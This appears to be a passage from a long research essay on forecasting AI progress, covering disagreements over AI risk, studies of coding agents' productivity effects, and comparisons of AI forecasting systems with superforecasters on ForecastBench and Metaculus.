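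The groups also differed on which evidence mattered most. The concerned participants' most important questions were mostly about research on making AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics gave more weight to questions about new lethal technologies and AI systems harmfully seeking power. AI's near-term economic effects and many of the measures of AI progress would have told neither side much about the risk, so there was little reason to expect the surprising benchmark results since 2023 to settle the argument.

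The two sides understood each other's arguments, though the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant only 31. But they started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others to extinction. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on arguments with several theoretical steps.

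The typical concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, while the typical sceptic expected this in 2450. Yet the two groups gave similar odds that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. The median was 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics.

The two groups' forecasts of AI risk were much closer for the next thousand years than for the period to 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause either extinction, a fall of at least half in the human population, or very low well-being. The gap narrowed partly because this question included less extreme harms than the one about catastrophe by 2100. The longer period also narrowed it, because the sceptics spread the risk over many centuries while the concerned group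 expected most of it before 2100.

The two groups may disagree less about what to do than their forecasts for 2100 suggest. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should prompt the same policies as a 25% chance. But the sceptics' median forecast was 0.12%, so these two may have been more worried than most.

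## Does daily use of coding agents improve a person's forecasts?

Using coding agents every day probably helps people notice what AI can already do, but there is little evidence that it improves their forecasts. In an experiment in early 2025, programmers thought AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down. Economists and machine-learning experts were even further off, so the experiment doesn't show that outside observers judge AI better. None of the studies below scores daily users and superforecasters on the same questions.

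### What users might know

On the day a new model comes out, someone who uses a coding agent at work can try it on a job that the previous model failed at. Published measurements take longer, and the technology newsletter Platformer points out that studies of AI at work lag far behind the models. It also says that daily users are more likely to pay for the best tools, while other people may know only the basic one that came with their email account.

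Users may also learn which failures are easy to fix. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, runs long projects with teams of agents. He described the results in spring 2026 in the group's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). Anthropic's Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a task, but he mostly got around this with better instructions and software that coordinates several agents. Someone who saw only the first attempts might have concluded that such tasks were years away. Greenblatt had less success getting around the models' poor judgement about what was worth doing, and he thinks their judgement is improving much more slowly. A benchmark that records only success or failure doesn't show which of these problems caused a failure.

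A few users can also try models or see their test scores before the public, like the Hypermind participant who already knew GPT-4's scores. But that is inside information, which would presumably help a superforecaster just as much.

### Why their experience might mislead them

People tend to give agents the work that agents do well, so their experience isn't a fair sample, and the bias could be large. Greenblatt estimates that on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, he estimates that it is only a half to a third as long as on METR's. If METR measured a horizon of 10 hours, a programmer with tasks of the first kind would see agents complete half of the projects that take people 200 hours. A colleague with tasks of the second kind would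 see them complete only half of the jobs that take people three to five hours, so the two could use agents every day and still form very different views of them.

Programmers may also expect AI to improve as quickly in other fields as it has in theirs. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) call software by far the most advanced application of generative AI and warn that their results may not apply to other work. Legal advice and management, for example, are much harder to grade automatically than code.

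Users may even be wrong about how much AI helps with their own work, and researchers can test this by experiment.

### The trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 programmers (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The programmers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

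Each programmer listed real tasks they needed to do, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI for each one. The 246 tasks took an average of two hours each. When they could use AI, most programmers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

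The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to forecast the result and offered them more money for more accurate answers. The table converts everyone's answers into the time needed with AI for a job that takes 100 minutes without it.

| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 minutes |
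| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The measured result has a confidence interval of 102 to 139 minutes, and even the lower bound is well above every forecast.

The programmers were fairly good at predicting how long each job would take, with a correlation between predicted and actual times of 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without it. But they misjudged the difference AI made, and many hours of using it moved their estimate only four minutes closer to the truth.

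The programmers were allowed but not required to use AI, so those who could tell when it would waste their time could also have avoided the slowdown by doing those jobs by hand. Becker and colleagues list overoptimism about AI as one of five likely causes of the slowdown. Some programmers said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

The programmers still did better than the outsiders. Their forecast was 43 minutes too low, compared with 57 for the machine-learning experts and 58 for the economists. This may be because they knew their own projects, not because they used AI. Nearly all of them had tried language models, but only 44% had used Cursor. The machine-learning experts included people from leading AI companies and did no better than the economists, so knowing how AI works doesn't seem to have helped much with this question.

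The trial tested whether people could judge AI's effect at the time, not whether they could predict how it would change. Someone who always overestimates the effect by the same factor could still forecast its growth correctly. The trial also used tools that are now well out of date, and its participants were experts working on code they knew very well. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code.

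### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time spent on tasks by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the one for the returning group runs from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those METR surveyed said they held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One programmer compared working without AI to walking across the city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another finished none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made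 people less willing to work without AI. The missing people and tasks are probably the ones that AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain is larger than its estimates.

This makes it harder to tell whose judgement to trust, because the people who rely on AI most are now the hardest to test. Their refusal to work without AI is some evidence that it helps them, but not of how much, because many programmers in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down.

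METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each person to use AI for all of their tasks or none, but the people most enthusiastic about AI would then be even less likely to sign up.

### Users' own estimates

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, half of whom regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast but raised its value by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR phrased the question.

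Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which jobs people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week. But if she would never have spent a week on it, she has gained much less than a week's worth of useful work.

METR also asked how much AI tools multiplied the value of respondents' work in other years. The median respondent recalled a multiplier of 1.3 for March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 for March 2027, which is growth of 54% in the first year and 25% in the second. So using AI tools every day doesn't seem to have made respondents expect the recent pace to continue. They expected their gains to slow down, much as superforecasters expected of benchmark progress. They may turn out to be right, since the value of someone's work can grow more slowly than AI improves.

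There are good reasons to doubt the size of the gains they reported. People who used AI more reported larger gains, while METR's own staff reported the smallest of any group. They knew about the first trial and may have corrected, or overcorrected, for people's tendency to overestimate. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value of their work.

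The sample is also far from random, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR would like to survey the same people again to see whether their forecast of 2.5 times matches what they report in 2027, but this wouldn't show whether either number is accurate. METR knows of only one study that has compared people's own estimates with an experiment on the same people, its own trial from early 2025.

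### More code, but not much more software

Records of what programmers produce avoid some of the problems with self-reports. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

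The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Part of that rise might have happened without AI. A more cautious estimate by He and colleagues is a 1.46-fold increase, based on comparing each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and with that of coworkers in the same month. The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request nearly doubled in length.

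Someone who had tried the tools only briefly would probably have underestimated their effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, kept rising with use, and had roughly doubled after nine months. These figures don't fully separate the effect of practice from other causes, because the models improved over the same months and productive people may use AI more.

Starting to use AI also raised output more in newer code. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. This fits the early 2025 trial, in which everyone worked on large, mature projects. A programmer at a new company could therefore easily overestimate how much AI raises output in the rest of the industry.

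With more code to review, each reviewer's load also doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and more of those reviews were approvals without a comment. The company didn't undo a larger share of the changes afterwards, but He and colleagues couldn't measure whether the additional code was worth having.

Demirer and colleagues used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to estimate how much output increases when a developer adopts every generation of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

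| Measure of output | Output with AI compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues found that a 180% increase in commits led to only a 30% increase in releases, the finished versions that people can install. They also found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four.

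Their explanation is that AI output and human effort complement each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the time people spend reviewing and releasing it. Suppose code *C* and human effort *H* matter equally and both start at 1. Output is then (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%, unless people also do more or AI takes over their part of the work. The equal weights are only for illustration, but because of this limit, someone can be right about how fast AI writes code and still badly overestimate how much software companies will ship.

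Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a whole day. A superforecaster who had never used a coding agent but expected practical barriers to slow progress, as Mayland did for driverless taxis, might have predicted the number of releases better than those developers. But agent users who spend their days reviewing other people's code would have noticed one such barrier, the growing queue of code to review, long before economists measured it. METR recommends asking managers and productivity researchers about AI's effects instead of relying mainly on the people who write the code.

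Both studies cover only part of the industry. The study by He and colleagues looked at one company with unusually good access to AI. Demirer and colleagues relied mostly on public projects and had no data on software that companies build for internal use, which may go through fewer steps between being written and being used.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic's employees use its models heavily, often before anyone else, so their judgement should be a good test of the value of hands-on knowledge. In a 2025 survey, Anthropic found that its engineers and researchers used Claude in 60% of their work and thought it made them 50% more productive. They said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work Claude helped with, which suggests that some of the gain was in less important tasks. The figures are rough because the *Claude at Work Survey* asked people to choose from ranges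 such as "40-60% more done in the same time".

Later estimates from staff were much higher. Those who used Opus 4.6 in early 2026 thought it had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. In a podcast interview that February, Dario Amodei put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20%. Both estimates could be right if the extra code had to wait for people or computing power, but a forecaster would draw very different conclusions from each.

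Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its next model, Mythos Preview. Greenblatt, who works with agents all the time, doesn't take this estimate from other heavy users at face value. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he argues that its meaning is unclear. Taken literally, it would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI help and technical employees who worked four times as fast. If that were true, he says, he would radically shorten his timeline for AI automating AI research.

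Anthropic has also asked staff whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Their answers mattered for its safety assessment of Opus 4.6 because the model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says a survey of 16 employees was Anthropic's main basis for concluding that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do an entry-level researcher's job. One of the 16 never directly answered whether the model was likely to be able to do the job within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the later model's safety report, says one of 18 employees thought that model could replace an entry-level researcher.

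These answers are some of the best evidence for the value of hands-on knowledge. Someone who looked only at the test scores might have thought the model could replace a researcher, but Anthropic's staff mostly denied that it could take over a colleague's job. They said this despite reporting very large productivity gains, so they weren't simply enthusiastic about everything. However, the samples were tiny, Anthropic had a commercial interest in the answer, and no one tested it by replacing a researcher with the model.

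### Ryan Greenblatt's changing forecasts

Greenblatt has published more than one dated probability that AI will be able to do all of an AI company's research and development by the start of 2029. Few heavy users of coding agents publish repeated forecasts of the same event.

| When | Probability |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% |
| After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 | 15% |
| Spring 2026 | about 26% |

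He also gives a figure of 30% in 2026 for a weaker milestone, which requires only that a company would be better off firing everyone working on AI research than going back to the AI of 2020. His final forecast under the stricter definition was almost the same as his first.

He based his first change, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), almost entirely on benchmarks. He had thought AI might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then, and it hadn't. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days so far that year, faster than the historical 210 days, but he suspected that a single jump explained the difference. He expected them to double about every 170 days over the next two years. He thought AI was unlikely to manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, because that would require a doubling every 96 days.

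By his later account, horizons doubled about every three and a half months (107 days) in 2025. That is much closer to the 96 days he had considered unlikely than to the 170 he had expected. He had still forecast faster growth than the LEAP superforecasters did eight months later, when their median implied a doubling about every 209 days.

He gave four main reasons for shortening his forecast in 2026:

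- Several new models had exceeded his expectations, both on benchmarks and in other ways.
- Agents had completed very large software tasks, in his own projects and in other people's.
- He expected companies to use much more computing power for training that year.
- Better software for coordinating agents was making more difference than he had expected.

The second and fourth reasons came mostly from running agents or seeing what they had built, and the first came partly from benchmarks. He doesn't say how much each reason contributed to the increase.

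His own experiments did lead him to revise an estimate that METR's tasks couldn't have tested. He had expected the time horizon on easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but he now estimates about 20 times. He had given agents two software projects that he thought would take people between three and 30 years. After he spent an hour or two writing guidance, the agents completed what looked to him like three to 12 months of useful work on these projects, though the code was poor and he sometimes had to tell them to keep going.

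The agents did much worse on a difficult AI research task, making about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to just over a week. They had trouble finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. This weakness also kept Greenblatt from raising his forecast further, because most AI research is expensive to check or requires good judgement. He avoided the mistake of assuming that AI would soon be as good at everything as it was at his software projects, but he is only one researcher, and an unusually careful one, so other people who use agents daily may still make it.

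It is too early to say whether running agents made his forecasts more accurate. His main forecast can't resolve until the end of 2028. He also predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is a very bold forecast, but there is no agreed set of such tasks to score it on, and he hasn't revealed what his own projects were. He describes his probabilities as unstable and says he moved towards later dates within a week just by thinking more.

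### How to test whether use helps

In its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) introduced a survey that asks a broader group of users, among other things, whether their use of AI affects what they expect from it. The Decoder reports that about 26% of the Claude users who answered expected AI to take over most of their work tasks within 12 months. Anthropic could ask the same people again in 2027, but it would only be comparing one self-report with another.

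Comparing the accuracy of current users and superforecasters wouldn't answer the question either. Superforecasters have far more practice with probabilities, and users know more about software, so a difference in accuracy could come from one or the other. A better test would take skilled forecasters who don't use coding agents and randomly give half of them a good one, with paid time to use it on their own projects. The other half would get the same amount of paid time to read about AI. If the users then forecast better, the reason would be that they had used the agent, not that they had paid extra attention to AI.

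The experiment would need to last at least nine months, because He and colleagues found that the effects of AI tools kept growing for that long. A group of professional programmers should answer the same questions, on the same days and with the same starting values. Anyone with access to unreleased models should be in a separate group, since their advantage might come only from seeing those models early.

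Finding enough people would be difficult. By the usual statistical standards, comparing two groups requires about 16/*d*² people in each, where *d* is the difference in accuracy in standard deviations. To detect a difference of 0.18, the gap between the best and worst groups in the XPT, the organisers would need about 500 people per group. Good Judgment's network has nearly 200 superforecasters, which is only enough to detect a difference of about 0.4 or more if they are split evenly between the groups. The organisers could also recruit other skilled forecasters, and could reduce the number they need by measuring everyone's accuracy beforehand.

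The questions should cover benchmark scores, what programmers produce, what companies release and sell, and progress outside software. If users do better only on the benchmarks, hands-on experience helps people judge what AI can do but not predict its effects. If they also do worse on releases and sales, that would suggest that seeing an agent finish a day's work in minutes makes people forget how much other work remains.

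## What did superforecasters predict about AI systems that forecast?

The median superforecaster in LEAP expected AI systems to beat a superforecaster benchmark in 2028, and the median expert expected this in 2030. Even 2028 was probably too late, because by the summer of 2026 the best systems were about as accurate as top human forecasters on short-run questions. Forecasting is superforecasters' own work, so their predictions about AI forecasting give some evidence of whether doing a job helps people foresee its automation.

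### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench, FRI's benchmark for AI forecasters, includes only questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, describe the original design, and Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe a later version. Every two weeks, FRI releases a new set of yes/no questions of two kinds, which count equally towards the score:

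- Software writes the dataset questions from templates and public data on subjects such as armed conflict, share prices and inflation. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later.
- The market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

The human baseline is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters who answered 200 questions in July 2024. The superforecasters easily beat the best language model, and the leading models of the time were about as accurate as the median forecast from a survey of the public.

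Newer models have answered entirely different questions from the superforecasters, so FRI adjusts Brier scores for difficulty. On market questions, it judges difficulty by how accurate the market was. On dataset questions, it uses the scores of models that took part in several rounds. For example, suppose the superforecasters scored 0.08 in 2024 and an old model scored 0.13 on the same questions. If the old model scores 0.16 on a later set, that set appears to be harder by 0.03. A new model that scores 0.11 on the later set gets an adjusted score of 0.08, equal to the superforecasters'.

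This works only if the old model still forecasts as well as it did. If its knowledge has gone out of date, it may do worse on questions that are no harder than the earlier ones, and the new model will seem better than it is.

### When would AI catch up?

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported an adjusted score, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The best model score was improving by about 0.016 a year, and they projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They also quoted two guesses from a podcast with the election forecaster Nate Silver and the economist Tyler Cowen.

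FRI published LEAP's fifth survey wave in February 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the results from both FRI's short summary and its full report. Also in February, Metaculus (2026) projected when AI would overtake its Pros, skilled forecasters who are selected for their record on the site but are not necessarily superforecasters.

| Forecast | When AI would match or beat top human forecasters |
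|---|---|
| Tyler Cowen | In 1–2 years |
| FRI's extrapolation | November 2026 |
| Metaculus' projection for its Pros | Mid-2027 |
| LEAP superforecasters | 2028 |
| LEAP experts | 2030 |
| LEAP public | 2033 |
| Nate Silver | In 10–15 years |

The superforecasters gave the earliest date of the three LEAP groups, but it was more than a year later than FRI's extrapolation. As with other benchmarks, the typical superforecaster seems to have expected progress to slow.

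Practising forecasting may have helped superforecasters to beat the experts on this question. Where the two groups disagreed in LEAP's 2025 surveys, experts usually expected faster progress, but here superforecasters did. A few months later, however, superforecasters also gave an earlier date than experts for an eight-hour time horizon. That question was mostly about software, which few superforecasters write for a living, so they may have become more optimistic about AI in general. Silver is also a professional forecaster, and he expected far slower progress in AI forecasting than there has been.

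### What a win would mean

FRI's summary called superforecasters the "most bullish" group on automated forecasting. Good Judgment objected that many who gave early dates also thought beating ForecastBench wouldn't show much. The full report includes this point, but the summary mentions only that people debate the significance of the achievement.

Some respondents thought the benchmark favoured AI because many of its questions are about weather, sport or finance, where looking up a lot of data helps. Others pointed out that FRI tests many systems every two weeks. As one put it, "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". If 100 systems each had an independent 2% chance of beating the mark by luck, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did.

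The summary was right about who gave the earliest date, but "bullish" is too strong, because someone who thinks the benchmark is easier to beat than superforecasters are must expect AI to overtake superforecasters after 2028. One superforecaster took the opposite view of the benchmark, writing that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI because it requires excellent calibration and knowing when not to be confident.

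### FRI's claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, much as Mayland did by hand, then searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

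FRI tested each system against the assumption that it was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if that assumption is true, was 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it either, since a comparison with too little data would also fail to find a difference.

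AI matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, a month earlier than Bastani and colleagues had projected. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above superforecasters on market questions, four months after the projected date for parity. So for this benchmark, extending the trend in a straight line predicted AI's progress more accurately than the typical superforecaster did.

AI may not yet have beaten the baseline in the sense LEAP asked about. The superforecasters' median is still in the top row of the July table that de Neufville reproduces, and the Forecasting Research Institute says its results are more consistent with parity than with a clear AI win. But the gap is so small that AI will probably pass the baseline well before 2028.

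### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline has not changed since July 2024. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally rely heavily on teamwork and updating.

These criticisms are fair, but the human baseline also has an advantage. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out that a crowd's median forecast is usually more accurate than any one member's, so comparing it with a single model favours the humans. This matters less for Cassi's system, which is itself a kind of crowd.

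The frozen baseline would be too low if superforecasters have improved since 2024, perhaps by using AI, or if the difficulty adjustment scores new models too favorably. FRI acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

A more serious problem is that a system can score very well on market questions by copying the market's forecast. On the leaderboard that allows extra tools, FRI shows models the market's current forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market's, and that it submitted the exact market figure on 26 of 122 questions. *The Copier Line*, an outside analysis of these scores, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably did better.

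The original scoring rule makes copying the crowd even safer. Until a market question resolves, Karger and colleagues score a forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. A forecaster who correctly disagrees with the crowd is penalized until the crowd agrees or the question resolves.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI forecaster did no better than the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market gave it a chance in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, which earned them a perfect Brier score of 0, but a forecast of 92% would have scored 0.0064, so their advantage was tiny. If they had been wrong, they would have scored 1, the worst possible. A handful of decisions chosen by Good Judgment can't show that its superforecasters have better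 judgement in general.

### A contest on the same questions

Metaculus has run a better comparison, because its Pros and bots answer the same new questions at about the same time. In its January to April 2026 tournament, ten Pros forecast 99 questions. They had three days per question and could discuss it with each other. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus then compared the Pros' combined forecasts with those of the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions.

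On a yes/no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of *b*/*p*, where *b* and *p* are the probabilities the bots and the Pros gave to what happened. A negative score means the Pros did better. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives these average scores.

| Tournament | Bots' average score against Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
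| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

If the Pros gave a 70% probability to what happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 69%. The Pros' lead in 2026 was not statistically significant (p = 0.247).

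Several of Good Judgment's objections don't apply to this result, because the human forecasts were new, the Pros could work together and the bots couldn't copy them. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus' statement that Pros were winning every contest "by a large margin", but it did so before Metaculus published the spring result.

Nine of the ten individual Pros still had a higher total score than every bot. The Pros also beat the bot team on 64% of the questions, though the bot team's wins tended to be by larger margins. The bots did better than the Pros on questions that asked for a number and worse on the other kinds, but Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

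All the questions resolved within a few months, so the contest says little about forecasts for 2030.

### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, ahead of hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth.

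The win is weaker evidence than the contest with the Pros. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that a Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck can easily decide who comes first. De Neufville compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

A chatbot would not have done as well either. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple bot using Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd in the spring Cup among the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The leading systems add their own research tools and ways of combining forecasts. Their developers can also test changes on past events by giving a model only the information available at the time. This doesn't work with human forecasters, who can't forget how an election turned out.

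### Why de Neufville changed his mind

De Neufville's 2025 view that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters fits the tournament results of the time. The Pros had just beaten the bots by their largest margin yet, and the bots had shown no clear improvement over four tournaments. Those results gave little reason to expect near-parity within a year, although ForecastBench showed steady progress.

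Besides the new results and AI's success in mathematics, he changed his mind because he came to think that judgement matters less in forecasting than he had believed. People learn from experience how things tend to go, and language models lack much of this knowledge. But he now thinks human forecasters often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, so it can base almost every part of a forecast on past cases and detailed analysis. Preseen, the AI forecasting company he works with, has an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another.

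De Neufville's experience as a forecaster didn't initially help him see how forecasting might be automated. He knew which parts required human judgement, and seems to have assumed that a machine would need the same judgement. Programmers who use coding agents could make a similar mistake about their own work. His experience was more useful once the systems had improved, because he could explain what they were doing differently.

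He says AI forecasters still can't read some web pages, are sometimes too confident and sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make. He expects developers to fix the web page problem fairly easily, and notes that people make the other two mistakes too.

### Commercial interests

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it would lose business if clients decided that a much cheaper AI system was just as good. It says it hasn't found language models equal to superforecasters in its client work, but admits that the sample is small. It also uses AI for tasks such as writing questions and reports, and argues that people and AI work best together.

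The start-ups have the opposite interest. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are among the quickest to buy their forecasts, and that the British government has used the start-up Mantic. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but this was not typical, as it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and early September.

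FRI and Metaculus have a less clear interest in whether humans or AI systems forecast better. Tetlock, FRI's president, cofounded Good Judgment, but FRI gets more attention for its benchmark when it announces a milestone. Metaculus offers clients its human Pros but also runs the bot tournaments. Its finding that the Pros were only narrowly ahead of the bots is more credible than the claims of Good Judgment or the start-ups, because Metaculus published the scores and had no obvious reason to favour either side.

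### Can AI forecast AI progress?

Neither FRI nor Metaculus seems to have published separate scores for AI forecasters on questions about AI progress. Metaculus lists AI among the tournament's topics, but it breaks down the scores by type of question, not by topic. Some of its questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public, are about AI companies rather than what AI can do. ForecastBench's dataset questions are mostly about subjects other than AI.

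The overall scores are therefore a poor guide to how well these systems would predict next year's benchmarks. Superforecasters in the XPT matched experts overall but did badly on AI, and AI forecasters could have the same weakness. The standard prompt for Metaculus' own bots includes an instruction to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for most tournament questions, since about two-thirds of that spring's yes/no questions resolved as no, but it may have contributed to the low forecasts of AI progress.

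Limited evidence suggests that AI forecasters have also been too cautious. Scott Alexander reports on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof holds and the question doesn't require the prize committee's approval, the forecast will have a Brier score of about 0.90, though this is one example and not a systematic test.

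Alexander suggests that forecasters may have made one large, correlated error that won't recur, or that starting from base rates may work worse for AI than reasoning from a theory of what drives progress.

He asked FRI's researchers whether telling an AI forecaster to assume fast AI progress would improve its forecasts. They said it doesn't, because the system just raises its estimates on every question related to AI without working out what would follow. Its forecasts of benchmark results might become more accurate, but it would also predict more job losses and faster economic growth, and cautious forecasts on those questions have done well so far.
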